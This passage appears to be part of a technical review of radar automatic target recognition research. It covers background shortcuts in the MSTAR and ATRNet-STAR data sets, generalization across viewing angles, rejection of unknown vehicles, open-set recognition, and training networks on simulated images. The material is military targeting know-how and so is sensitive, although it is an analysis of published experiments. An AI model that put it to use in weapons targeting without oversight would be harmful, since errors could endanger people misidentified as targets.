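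The surroundings therefore clearly lower accuracy in new scenes, at least for this network. The size of the shortcut's contribution is uncertain. It could be less than 8 points if contrast explains part of the gain, or much more if the ground inside the square matters.

### Pretraining on radar images

A network pretrained on photographs has not learned to distinguish a vehicle's radar echoes from those of grass, so pretraining on radar images might help. *SARATR-X* (2024) introduced a foundation model for this purpose, a network that learns general features from a large collection of images and that others can adapt to particular tasks. It learned from about 180,000 unlabeled radar images by predicting features of hidden parts of each image, mainly edges and outlines at several scales.

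Shaya put SARATR-X through the same tests as ConvNeXt.

| Test | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, whole chip | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| SOC-40, whole chip | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| SOC-40, background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| New scenes, whole chip | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| New scenes, vehicle square only | 26.1% | 30.8% |

SARATR-X was better than the other network at identifying a vehicle from the ground around it, in every training run and on both data sets. This difference does not appear in the standard scores, because the two networks do about equally well on whole chips.

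Shaya's conclusion that SARATR-X "leans on the background more" is slightly stronger than the experiment supports. The background-only networks were trained only on the ground, so their scores measure how much information SARATR-X can extract from the ground, not how much it uses when the vehicle is also visible. In the new scenes, removing the background helped SARATR-X by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt by 8.0. The difference is consistent with SARATR-X using the background more, but it is small.

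Shaya suggests that predicting hidden parts of radar images teaches a network to model terrain well. This is plausible because the vehicle takes up only about an eighth of a typical ATRNet-STAR chip, so a network trained this way on such images would mostly be predicting ground. Shaya did not test this explanation and used only one foundation model, adapted in one way. Which of the two networks does better in new scenes depends on the training method, since Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X slightly ahead.

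In *SARATR-X-v2*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed what the network has to predict. Their successor model combines features at six scales, which they chose because speckle hardly affects them. They report leading results on twelve benchmarks. But a network that resists speckle can still learn the layout of the ground, so the new model needs a background-only test too.

In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025), Inkawhich, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, took DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on photographs, and continued its training on about 110,000 unlabeled radar images. To compare models, Inkawhich left each one unchanged and gave every test image the label of the training image with the most similar features. On the scene split, which tests models on new scenes, the adapted DINOv2 scored 20.8% and SARATR-X 5.5%. Models like SARATR-X usually do poorly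 without further adjustment, which explains why its score is so far below Shaya's 16.8%.

Another version of DINOv2 reached 45.2%, but its extra training had included the SOC-40 training chips, without their labels. Those chips are a random 70% of the whole data set, so they include about 70% of the test images in the scene split. The 45.2% therefore doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar scenes. The system still misidentified more than half the vehicles, but the result suggests that unlabeled images from a new area can help a great deal. An air force could collect such images before it knew what was in them.

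This version also scored 96.7% on SOC-40, slightly above the best official result, by copying the label of the most similar training image. Such a simple method should do well on a test set full of near-duplicates of training images.

Software can also try to separate the vehicle from the ground without being given an outline. Jang, Cho and Kim (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion*, combined SARATR-X's features with features sensitive to fine radar detail, and trained a system to divide each chip into two parts. On SOC-40, its average overlap with the labeled vehicle region was 37%, against 32% for the best earlier method they tested. These scores don't measure recognition, but with so little overlap, a recognizer that relied on the system would probably lose parts of many vehicles or keep a lot of ground.

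### Depression angle with a fixed number of images

Training on more angles might make a recognizer more reliable, but it usually also means training on more images, so it can be hard to tell which of the two helped. Shaya kept the training set at 230 image chips per vehicle type, divided equally among the training angles. Shaya trained networks on all 14 combinations of one, two or three of the four depression angles, and tested each network at the angles left out of its training.

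Networks trained at a single angle averaged 57% accuracy on images 15 degrees away from that angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The figures in parentheses are for held-back images at the training angle.

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88.0%) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | (87.8%) | 71.0% | 30.0% |
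| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | (89.2%) | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | (82.8%) |

Training at more angles did not help. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks averaged 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. For tests at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0%, but splitting the same number of images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9%, because half the images came from a less useful angle. Extra angles might help with many more images at every angle, but Shaya did not test that.

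At a gap of 15 degrees, individual results ranged widely around the average, from 36.7% to 72.5%, so the size of the gap predicts the score poorly unless the angle itself is also known. Shadows change fastest at shallow angles, not at steep ones as Shaya suggests. Shaya is right that layover changes fastest at steep angles, and suggests the same of the brightest reflections. For a part two meters above the ground, going from 45 to 60 degrees shortens the shadow by less than 1 meter but increases the layover by about 1.5 meters. The low scores at 60 degrees could mean that the networks depend more on the bright points than on the shadow.

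Shaya used whole chips in this experiment, so the change in the vehicle's appearance may not account for all of the loss. The ground also looks different from a new angle, so a network that had learned the ground would lose that clue too. Near-duplicates probably raise the scores at the training angle and so exaggerate the drop to the next angle. Repeating the experiment with target-only chips would remove some of the ground's influence.

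### Off-center and rotated vehicles

Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, reports that moving and rotating the vehicles is enough to greatly reduce a recognizer's accuracy. A network scored 93% on MSTAR but 41% on images that Milligan describes as coming from ATRNet-STAR. Milligan argues that networks do well on MSTAR partly because every vehicle is centered against a plain background.

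The 41% cannot be an ordinary ATRNet-STAR result, because Milligan's results cover ten military types, including the T-72 and the BMP-2, and ATRNet-STAR's own 40 types are all civilian. Milligan also credits the data set to a 2020 report from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The images might come from SOC-50, which includes MSTAR's ten types, but Milligan does not mention that split.

The description of the network is also unclear. Milligan says that the same trained network was used in both tests, but four of the ten types in the second test are missing from the list of types in the first. A network that was never trained on those four types could not have identified them. Milligan calls the paper a work in progress, and until these details are clear, the drop from 93% to 41% is not usable evidence about either data set.

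Other tests give better evidence on both points. Schumacher and Rosenbach's test with off-center MSTAR vehicles showed that position can matter a lot, at least for a simple classifier. To test rotation, Liu and colleagues' azimuth split uses headings from 0 to 60 degrees for training and the rest for testing. SARATR-X scored 46.7% on headings from 300 to 360 degrees, 28.9% from 60 to 120 degrees, and 12.3% from 240 to 300 degrees. The first two ranges both border the training headings, but the range from 300 to 360 degrees is also their mirror image. Most vehicles look much the same from the left and the right, which probably explains why the network did best there.

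## Vehicles the system was never shown

Every vehicle in those tests was of a type the network had trained on. In use, a radar would also pick up tractors, buses, bulldozers and other countries' trucks. A forced-choice classifier would label each of these as one of the types in its library.

Dudgeon gives a standard formula for choosing the name, and it also explains the mistake. If s is the image and x is a type of vehicle, Bayes' rule gives the probability of that type as

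p(x | s) = p(s | x) × p(x) / Σ [ p(s | x′) × p(x′) ]

Here p(s | x) measures how well the image fits type x, and p(x) is how common that type is. The sum covers only the types in the library, so their probabilities add up to 100% even when the vehicle's true type is not among them. The following invented example uses three equally common types.

| Object in the image | Fit to tank | Fit to truck | Fit to personnel carrier | Probability of "tank" |
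|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 80% |
| Bulldozer | 0.000020 | 0.000001 | 0.000004 | 80% |

The bulldozer fits every type a thousand times worse than the tank does, but the division cancels that factor of a thousand. Neural networks usually end with a similar step, called softmax, which turns raw scores into percentages that add up to 100.

Dudgeon described two safeguards from the 1990s, which require the winning type to have a minimum probability and a clear lead over the runner-up. Neither would reject this bulldozer, because its probabilities are identical to the tank's. They help when an unknown vehicle resembles two library types about equally. A threshold on the fit itself, like the minimum matching score in the Lincoln classifier, could separate the two objects. Designers could also add confusers to the library, but Dudgeon warned that they may lack the information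 to model a confuser, or enough images of it.

### How rare targets produce false alarms

Even a good rejection rule can give poor results when targets are rare. Suppose a system accepts 95% of targets and only 5% of confusers. For every 1,000 vehicles it examines, the results depend on how many are targets:

| Share of vehicles that are targets | Targets accepted | Confusers accepted | Share of alarms that are false |
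|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

This system would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of targets and confusers, but on a road where one vehicle in twenty is a target, half of its alarms would be false.

For nine in ten alarms on that road to be right, the system could mistake only about one confuser in 180 for a target. By the reasoning the Philco-Ford engineers used in 1968, a tester would have to show the system about 540 confusers without a mistake to be 95% confident that it met this rate. The confusers would also need to be varied, because a tester could learn little about how the system handles buses from 540 views of one bulldozer.

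### One-class learning at Sandia

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories looked for networks that could learn what a target looks like without examples of everything else. *One-class generalization in second-order backpropagation networks for image classification* (Moya and Hostetler, 1990) begins with the finding that a simple network trained on views of vehicles taken every 10 degrees could recognize the same vehicles from new directions, but could not also reject other objects.

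The Sandia group blamed open decision boundaries. Philco-Ford's threshold unit has an open boundary. If tanks are longer and brighter than trucks, the unit can separate them by adding length and brightness and classifying anything above a set total as a tank. An object ten times as long and bright as any tank will then exceed that total by more than a tank does. A closed boundary surrounds the training examples, so it can exclude an object that differs too much from them in any direction.

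Moya, Koch and Hostetler's *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications* (1993) divided the task into three kinds of generalization. Within-class generalization means recognizing new examples of a target, between-class generalization means telling known classes apart, and out-of-class generalization means rejecting objects from classes absent from training. It compared three networks on radar images, and the best, ART 2-A, scored 100% on all three kinds of generalization.

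ART 2-A stores a set of typical patterns. It treats an image's features as an arrow, x, and compares its direction with that of each stored pattern, p. The image matches if

(x · p) / (|x| × |p|) ≥ ρ

where ρ is a setting called vigilance. At a vigilance of 0.95, an image must point within about 18 degrees of a stored pattern, and at 0.99 within about 8 degrees. During training, an image that matches nothing becomes a new pattern. Afterward, the system can reject such an image as unknown.

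The perfect score warrants some caution because the results were sensitive to the vigilance setting. Raising it rejects more non-targets but also more unusual views of the target. Anyone who adjusts it after seeing the non-targets has used information about objects that are supposed to be unknown. *Cueing, feature discovery, and one-class learning for synthetic aperture radar* (Koch, Moya and colleagues, 1995) describes a later test that included partly hidden targets and "near-target" objects. This is a harder and more useful comparison than targets against trees, although the images were simulated.

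Later writers have often credited the 1993 paper with the term "one-class classification". The wording may well have started at Sandia before then, since Moya and Hostetler used "one-class generalization" in a title in 1990. Moya's *Constrained neural network architectures for target recognition* also argued that ATR needs a "one-class classifier". The idea was older, and T. C. Minter had used the term "single-class classification" in remote sensing in 1975.

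Lincoln Laboratory was also using this approach by 1993. *Discriminating Targets from Clutter* (Kreithen, 1993) describes a "one-class" algorithm for the discrimination stage. The algorithm accepts a region if its features lie within a set distance of those of targets. The man-made objects it accepted went to a classifier with a small library. *Performance of a 20-target MSE classifier* (Novak, Owirka and Brower, 1998) describes a later Lincoln system whose library was doubled from 10 targets to 20, which still left out all other vehicles.

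### Likelihood tests and correlation filters

Devore and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Target-centered models and information-theoretic segmentation for automatic target recognition*, directly tested how well an image fit the model of a vehicle. They used earlier images to estimate how strongly each part of the vehicle reflects radar, then predicted the statistics of an image of it from any direction. Their test for confusers, vehicles the system was never shown, was two-sided, so an image could fail by being brighter or darker in places than the model predicted.

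A simple test of this kind compares the power measured at each pixel with the power predicted for, say, a T-72. If r is the first divided by the second, the pixel's penalty is

r − ln(r) − 1

A pixel that matches the prediction has r = 1 and no penalty. One that is four times too bright gets a penalty of 1.6, and one that is four times too dark gets 0.6. The software adds up the penalties for each type and rejects the vehicle if even the lowest total is too high. The bulldozer in the first example would probably be rejected, because nothing offsets its poor fit.

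Devore and O'Sullivan also separated the vehicle from the clutter, which should limit the influence of the ground. They reported performance across a range of rejection thresholds, so users could choose one based on how rare they expected targets to be.

Correlation filters measure fit differently. The software slides a filter over the image, multiplying the overlapping values at each position and adding up the products. A target should produce a high, sharp peak, and the system rejects objects whose peak is too low. A filter built mainly from the average of many tank images could match many vehicles, because that average is a bright blur.

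In 2006 David Casasent and Ashit Nehemiah tested a filter called EMACH against MSTAR confusers, vehicles it hadn't been trained to recognize. EMACH subtracts a fraction, β, of the average training image from each training image, which reduces the influence of what the images have in common. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 12 in one image and 10 on average. The difference of 2 is a sixth of the pixel's brightness. With β at 0.8, the filter uses 12 − 8 = 4, and the difference is now half. This emphasis on detail helps the filter reject a truck with the same general shape as a tank, but it also makes the filter more sensitive to details that change when the tank's turret turns.

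### Open-set recognition

Each of these methods has a threshold, but none defines how much of the feature space far from its training data a classifier should be allowed to assign to known classes. Walter Scheirer and colleagues defined this in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). In their setting, training examples come only from known classes, but test examples can also come from unknown ones. The classifier must label examples from known classes correctly and reject the rest.

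They called the region far from all training examples "open space". Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier answers "target" and 0 elsewhere. The open-space risk is

R_O = ∫ f(x) dx over open space / ∫ f(x) dx over the whole region considered

Open space is the part of the classifier's "target" region that lies far from any target it has seen. Suppose the space is two-dimensional and we look at a disk of radius 10, where the training targets justify a "target" label only within a circle of radius 2, an area of 12.6. A straight boundary that labels half the disk "target" gives that label to an area of 157, of which 92% is open space. A circular boundary of radius 2.5 around the targets gives it to an area of 19.6, of which 36% is open space.

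Shrinking the boundary further would lower the risk but exclude more real targets. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimized R_O + λR_E, where R_E is the error on training data and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Their method added a second boundary parallel to the usual straight one, so that it also rejected objects too far into the "target" side.

Matthew Scherreik and Brian Rigling brought this approach to target recognition in *Open Set Recognition for Automatic Target Classification with Rejection* (2016). Their method gives each known class its own rejection threshold, which suits radar because some vehicles vary much more in appearance than others. A single threshold loose enough for a tank with a turning turret might be far too loose for a truck.

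*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the field, stresses that unknown objects can differ from the training classes in an enormous number of ways. The distances also depend on which features the network has learned. A network trained to separate tanks from trucks need not keep details that do not help with that task. If it measures little besides length, it will place a bulldozer as long as a tank among the tanks, well inside even the tightest boundary. Likewise, a network that has learned the brightness of the grass will place a bulldozer among the BTR-70s if the grass around it is as bright as the grass in the BTR-70 images.

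### Training networks to reject

One response is to train the network on objects it should reject. In *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* (2021), Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues added varied, unlabeled images from outside the library and trained the network to assign equal probability to every known type for those images, even after small deliberate alterations. In some settings this nearly doubled the network's ability to detect unknown objects. But if the extra images come from another radar or site, the network can learn to reject that radar or site rather than unfamiliar objects.

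Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, used a related method. Their networks learned to name ten types and to reject three others, then faced further types that were absent from training. To decide whether to reject a vehicle, the system measures the overall strength, F, of the 128 features that a network extracts from the image. Training adds a penalty of

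- max(50 − F, 0)² for a vehicle the network should name
- F² for a vehicle it should reject

When the feature magnitude F is 30, the loss is 400 for a vehicle the system should name and 900 for one it should reject. Training therefore pushes F up toward 50 for vehicles to name and down toward zero for vehicles to reject. The hope is that vehicles absent from training will also produce weak features.

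The training images were mostly simulated. These results are for networks that also had 250 real ones:

| System | Area under ROC curve | Accuracy on the ten types alone | Accuracy with confusers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.912 | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| Average of 25 networks | 0.952 | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| 25 networks combined by another network | 0.951 | 91.8% | 76.3% |

An area of 0.952 means that a randomly chosen target has stronger features than a randomly chosen confuser about 95% of the time. This system is considerably worse than the one in the base-rate example, despite the similar percentage. If the strengths of targets and confusers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that balances the two kinds of error accepts about 88% of targets and 12% of confusers. Where 5% of vehicles are targets, nearly three quarters of the system's alarms would be false. Accepting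 95% of targets and 5% of confusers would require an area of about 0.99.

Including confusers lowered the averaged system's accuracy by 18 points, partly because the system misidentified many of them as one of two library types. Flynn and colleagues set the rejection threshold at the point on the ROC curve with the largest difference between correct and mistaken rejections. Finding that point requires known confusers, and if they used the ones from the test, accuracy would probably be lower against a new set.

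### Unfamiliar images of familiar vehicles

A system that rejects whatever looks unfamiliar may also reject vehicles it could have identified correctly. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They trained networks on simulated radar images with heavy added noise. For each new image, they measured the distance between its features and those of the nearest training image, and flagged the new image if that distance exceeded a threshold that about 99% of training images fell below.

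| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar, range over four networks |
|---|---|
| Simulated, with added noise | 1–2% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% |
| Real MSTAR images at similar angles | 16–32% |
| Real MSTAR images at about 30° | 82–96% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% |
| Random noise | 100% |

The networks identified vehicles in the clean simulated images very accurately, although the detector flagged most of those images. The detector flagged the real images at similar angles less often, but the networks were less accurate on them. At 30 degrees, the network with the most flagged images was the most accurate of the four. Rainey and colleagues concluded that such a detector cannot replace a measure of accuracy.

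Some researchers argue that a detector should respond only to new classes, because a good classifier ought to cope with new conditions. Rainey and colleagues reply that such classifiers do not seem to exist yet. An operator needs a warning if a steeper viewing angle makes the system unreliable, but a detector that rejects every unfamiliar view will also discard many correct answers.

The test included no unfamiliar vehicles, which are the hard case. A detector that flags every photograph of a household object as unfamiliar may still accept a bulldozer as one of the vehicles it was trained on.

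### Did the ground give the unknown vehicles away?

Researchers who do test unknown vehicles often hold some MSTAR types out of training as the unknowns. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) showed that the results depend heavily on which types are held out. They trained A-ConvNet on five types and used its highest softmax probability to separate those from the other five. The separation was fairly clear when the 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 were the known types. It was much worse when they swapped the two groups, even though they used the test labels to pick the best threshold.

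The ground may have affected this test. Li and colleagues found that the BTR-70 and BRDM-2 stood on much brighter ground than the T-72, T-62 and ZSU-23/4, and that A-ConvNet relied on that brightness. Lee and Kim put the BTR-70 and BRDM-2 in one group and the other three vehicles in a second. The ground differs just as much after the swap, so it cannot by itself explain why only one arrangement worked, but it could have contributed to the good result.

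Lee and Kim proposed subtracting the features of one image from those of another, so that clutter common to both cancels. They found that this made detection more stable as the unknown types changed. They note that the method depends on the two scenes being similar. If a familiar tank appeared on new ground, some clutter would remain after the subtraction and could make the tank look like an unknown vehicle.

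A sound test would vary the vehicle and the ground separately:

| Vehicle | Ground from training | New ground |
|---|---|---|
| In the library | Accept | Accept |
| Not in the library | Reject | Reject |

The usual MSTAR test covers only two of these four cases: library vehicles on familiar ground and unknown vehicles on different ground. A detector that used only the ground could pass both. Flynn and colleagues' real images also come from MSTAR, so their score of 0.952 may depend on the ground too. Adding real training images raised their scores, but those images contained real ground as well as real vehicles. Researchers could create the other two cases in software by swapping the clutter, as Geng and colleagues did for ordinary classification.

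A similar problem arises with ships. *GEPC* (2026) describes a method that treats patches of empty sea as familiar and patches with a ship as unfamiliar. In one test, both kinds of patch come from the same data set, so the ship is the main difference. In another, the empty sea comes from one data set and the ships from a second, so a detector could pass by responding to a change in the sea or the radar instead of the ships. Empty sea from the second data set would be the natural control, since a sound detector should treat it as familiar.

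### When the library lacks a view

A library can also contain a vehicle but lack the view that the radar has of it. Shaya simulated this with the 40 vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR. In each of four runs, the network trained on 230 images of every type. For 30 types, the images were split evenly between two depression angles, while for the other 10 they were all from the first angle. The network then had to identify vehicles at the second angle. Each type was in the group with the missing view once.

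Shaya compared the results with those of networks that had no images of any type at the second angle.

| Training angle → test angle | Accuracy when all types lack the view | Accuracy on the 10 types when only they lack it | Their images given the name of one of the other 30 | Accuracy on the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% | 81.1% |
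| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% | 68.6% |

The 10 types had the same number of images at the same angle in both comparisons. Giving the network more information about the other vehicles made it worse at recognizing these 10.

Shaya's explanation is that the network used the viewing angle as a clue to the vehicle type. Every training image with the short shadows and strong layover of a 60-degree view showed one of the 30 types, so the network could reduce its training errors by ruling out the other 10 whenever it detected those features. In terms of Bayes' rule, it had learned that those 10 types have zero probability at 60 degrees, which was true of the training set only because of how Shaya had divided the images.

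Shaya notes that random guessing would assign 75% of the images to the 30 types, compared with the 89.5% observed. The effect is clearer among the errors alone. At the largest gap, 9.0% of the answers were right and 89.5% named one of the 30 types, which leaves 1.5% for the other nine types with the missing view. About 98% of the errors therefore named one of the 30 types, compared with 77% if the errors were random. Even at the smallest gap, where accuracy barely fell, 84% of the errors named one of the 30.

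The ground could be part of the clue, as in Shaya's other angle experiment, which also used whole chips. The network may instead have learned the 30 types' steep views so well that any steep view resembled one of them more than a shallow view of the right vehicle. Showing the network steep images with the vehicle removed would help separate these explanations. If the network still avoided the 10 names, it would be using the angle of the ground.

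Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but the experiment counted only the names the network gave and did not measure its confidence in them. A rejection threshold might have caught some of the errors.

Shaya also suggests a safeguard that doesn't require a better network. Software can compare the aircraft's depression angle with the nearest library view of each candidate type, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The check must include the types that the network did not choose. When the network was wrong in the 60-degree test, it nearly always chose a type with a complete set of views, so checking only the chosen type would have caught almost none of the errors. But checking all 40 types would have sent every 60-degree image to the analyst, including those of the 30 types that the network named correctly more than two thirds of the time.

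## SAMPLE: training on simulated radar images

Software can simulate radar images from views that no aircraft has recorded. This matters most for an adversary's vehicles, which an air force can rarely image from every side and may have to model from a few photographs and uncertain intelligence. In *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025) imitated this uncertainty by adding random errors to the surface of a simulated test object.

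Simulation also takes little computing time. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) produced 21,600 images of ten vehicles in about seven minutes on one graphics card, more than the 17,096 images in the whole public MSTAR release.

MSTAR's designers had also calculated signatures from vehicle models, but their software compared each calculated signature with the image it was analyzing. In the newer work, a neural network trains on the calculated images and then must recognize vehicles in real ones.

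### From a vehicle model to a chip

The simulation begins with a three-dimensional model of a vehicle, with a surface made of small flat facets. An engineer assigns each facet a material, such as metal, and places the vehicle on simulated ground. Salsa, the simulator that Camus and colleagues used, then sends out rays from the radar's direction and follows them as they bounce. A ray might hit the side of the hull and then the soil. At the last surface a ray hits, the program calculates how much of the wave returns to the antenna.

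The program adds up the returning waves, which can reinforce or cancel one another. For echoes of strength a₁, a₂ and so on, from points at distances r₁, r₂ and so on, the total is

E = Σ aₖ × exp(−i × 4π × rₖ / λ)

where λ is the wavelength, about 3 centimeters for the MSTAR radar. Suppose two equally strong echoes reinforce each other. If one panel moves back by 0.75 centimeters, its echo travels 1.5 centimeters farther, which is half a wavelength, and the two echoes cancel. A slightly misplaced hatch can therefore turn a bright point dark.

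The result is an image of perfectly sharp points. The software blurs them to the resolution of the real radar and adds background clutter and electronic noise. Salsa traces the rays only once, from the middle of the radar's flight path, so it ignores changes along the path. A more exact simulator would repeat the ray tracing for each of the hundreds or thousands of pulses that the radar sends as it flies.

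Simulation with one ray per square centimeter took seven minutes. Using one ray per square millimeter took about seven hours and did not make the recognizer more accurate on real images. With only one ray per 1,000 square centimeters, accuracy fell from 85% to 42%.

### Pairs of real and simulated images

The Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE in 2019 so that researchers could compare simulated and real images. It consists of pairs, each with a real chip from the MSTAR flights and a simulated chip of the same vehicle from the same direction. The public part has 1,345 pairs. Five of its ten vehicle types also appear in the public MSTAR release, including the T-72 and the BTR-70. The other five are American: the M1 and M60 tanks, the M2 fighting vehicle, the M35 truck and the M548 cargo carrier.

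*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how the team matched computer models of the vehicles to the real ones. The team started with models from the MSTAR program and corrected their errors. They then used photographs and notes from the radar collection to put doors, hatches and equipment in the right positions, checking details as small as the radar's wavelength. They wanted to remove differences between the modeled and real vehicles so that others could study the differences that remained.

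SAMPLE's makers matched the ground much less closely. The simulated ground is flat, empty and randomly rough, while the real ground has plants, rocks and varying soil. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes noticeable differences between the two in speckle and in how strongly the ground reflects. SAMPLE's makers expected a successful recognizer to ignore the background.

In the usual test, a network trains on 806 simulated chips at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and has to identify the vehicles in 539 real chips at 17 degrees. Liao, Wang and colleagues, in *A Frequency-Coupled Latent Space Facilitates Synthetic-to-Measured SAR Image Translation*, compared training on the two kinds of image:

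| Network | Trained on real images | Trained on simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98.7% | 43.6% |
| ResNet18 | 98.9% | 47.9% |
| Vision Transformer | 92.6% | 58.3% |

These losses are large for such favorable conditions. The simulated vehicles closely copy the individual vehicles in the test, and nobody could copy an enemy tank that closely from a few photographs.

### Making training harder

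Inkawhich and colleagues tried to close the gap in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (2021) without training on any real images. They used several general techniques that prevent a network from relying too heavily on details of its training images:

- Gaussian noise adds random values to the pixels.
- Dropout randomly switches off some of the features that the network has detected.
- Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct type to slightly below 100%.
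- Mixup blends two images and their labels.
- Cosine loss replaces the usual penalty for errors with one based on the angle between the network's output and the correct label.
- Adversarial training alters each image slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error.

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, list the accuracy of ResNet18 with each technique:

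| Technique | Without noise and dropout | With noise and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| No other technique | 63.8% | 88.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.5% | 91.1% |
| Mixup | 80.1% | 90.3% |
| Cosine loss | 75.7% | 89.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 89.5% |

Noise and dropout together added 24 points. A likely reason for this large gain is that noise hides the fine details that a simulator is most likely to get wrong. Label smoothing added 14 points on its own but only 3 on top of noise and dropout, so the techniques seem to correct much the same weakness. Averaging several networks' answers brought the best combinations to almost 95%.

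*SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks* (Kreucher, 2023) compared more than thirty networks on SAMPLE, most of them designed for photographs. Kreucher combined the networks with six ways of preparing the images and trained each combination 100 times. The preparation mattered a great deal. Pixel values in a radar image can differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, so simply scaling them between 0 and 1 lets a few very bright points dominate the training. Networks usually did best on images reduced to their 400 brightest pixels, with the values rounded to six levels.

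A chip has 16,384 pixels, so this method discards nearly 98% of them. That probably explains part of its success, because it removes most of the unrealistic simulated ground along with the real ground. Networks designed for radar did best overall, but many designed for photographs did fairly well with suitable preparation.

### One shortcut removed, others added

Simulation can break the link between ground and vehicle type found in MSTAR, because engineers can put every vehicle on the same simulated ground, or each vehicle on many kinds. *IRASNet* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that this helps. A ResNet trained on simulated images scored 93.8% on real chips and 87.7% on chips with unfamiliar clutter. When Geng and colleagues changed the clutter for networks trained on real MSTAR images, most fell from above 98% to about 55%. The difference is large, but the comparison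 is rough because the two teams used different vehicles and backgrounds.

The simulated ground can still mislead a network. Using a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to an answer, Jang and colleagues found that a network trained on simulated images still relied on clutter. Even identical ground can help a network identify the target if the software scales each chip by its brightest point, because the ground's brightness then depends on that point. The real MSTAR images may have this problem too.

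Errors in the vehicle models can create shortcuts too. In 2022, Camus and colleagues used models from the internet and compared them with photographs of the MSTAR vehicles. The spoilers on the BTR-60 model were too high, which produced strong corner reflections that the real vehicle lacked. The bulldozer's blade was raised instead of resting on the ground, and the software treated a log on the back of the ZSU-23/4 as metal. Each vehicle type had only one model, so all its simulated images contained the same errors. A network could learn to recognize the BTR-60 by its false reflections and score extremely well on held-back simulated images.

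The simulator itself also leaves traces in the images. Liao and colleagues found that SAMPLE's simulated images have too much power at low spatial frequencies, meaning in their broad, smooth patterns. The excess ranged from about 0.8 decibels (20%) for the ZSU-23/4 to about 2 decibels (58%) for the worst-matched vehicles. Because the excess varies by vehicle, it could help a network tell vehicles apart.

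Such traces would be more dangerous in a mixed training set. A challenge proposed with SAMPLE gives researchers real images of only some of the vehicle types. A network trained on real images of American tanks and simulated images of Russian ones could learn to label anything with the simulator's traces as Russian. In use, every image would be real, so the network might rarely report a Russian tank. The network in Shaya's experiment with missing angles made a similar error, avoiding types it had never seen at the test angle.

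Removing the ground from the simulation would not solve these problems, because radar waves also bounce between the vehicle and the soil. In their 2026 experiments, Camus and colleagues trained networks on simulated vehicles with different ground beneath them and tested them on real MSTAR images:

| Simulated ground | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
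| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| Nine rough surfaces, tested separately | 82.3–86.4% |
| Random mixture of the nine | 86.5% |

The mixture did as well as the best single surface, so it can be used without knowing what kind of ground the real vehicles will be on. This is an advantage over choosing the surface that scores highest on the test images.

### Has the gap closed?

Liao and colleagues reported the highest score on SAMPLE in these studies. They trained a network to translate simulated images into realistic ones, and a ResNet18 trained on the translations scored 98.1% on real images, less than a point below one trained on real images. But the translation network was itself trained on 806 real images of the same ten vehicles, and anyone who has those images can train a recognizer on them directly. The network might also have learned to add the patch of ground particular to each vehicle,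 which would restore the shortcut that simulation had removed.

Liao and colleagues ran a more useful test in which the translator learned from five vehicle types and then translated images of the other five. A recognizer trained on the translated images scored 93.9% on real images of those five types, compared with 68.9% without translation and 98.7% with real training images. When the headings were also new, the scores were 88.8%, 43.9% and 97.4%. An air force could similarly have real images of its own vehicles but none of the enemy's. However, all the real images in the test came from the MSTAR radar, and the recognizer had only five types to choose from.

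The results of Inkawhich and colleagues seem closer to training without real images, but choosing the method that scores highest on public test images still uses those images. Kreucher called the real images "validation chips", the usual name for images used to choose settings, and had no further set of real images for a final test.

Luck alone can make the best of many systems look better than it is. Suppose 180 systems, such as thirty networks with six kinds of preparation, all have a true accuracy of 90%. On 539 independent chips, their scores would vary with a standard deviation of

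√(0.9 × 0.1 / 539) = 1.3 percentage points

and the highest would be about 93.5% if the systems made independent errors. Networks tend to fail on the same images, so the actual bonus is probably smaller. Kreucher's 100 training runs average out luck in the training but not in the choice of test images.

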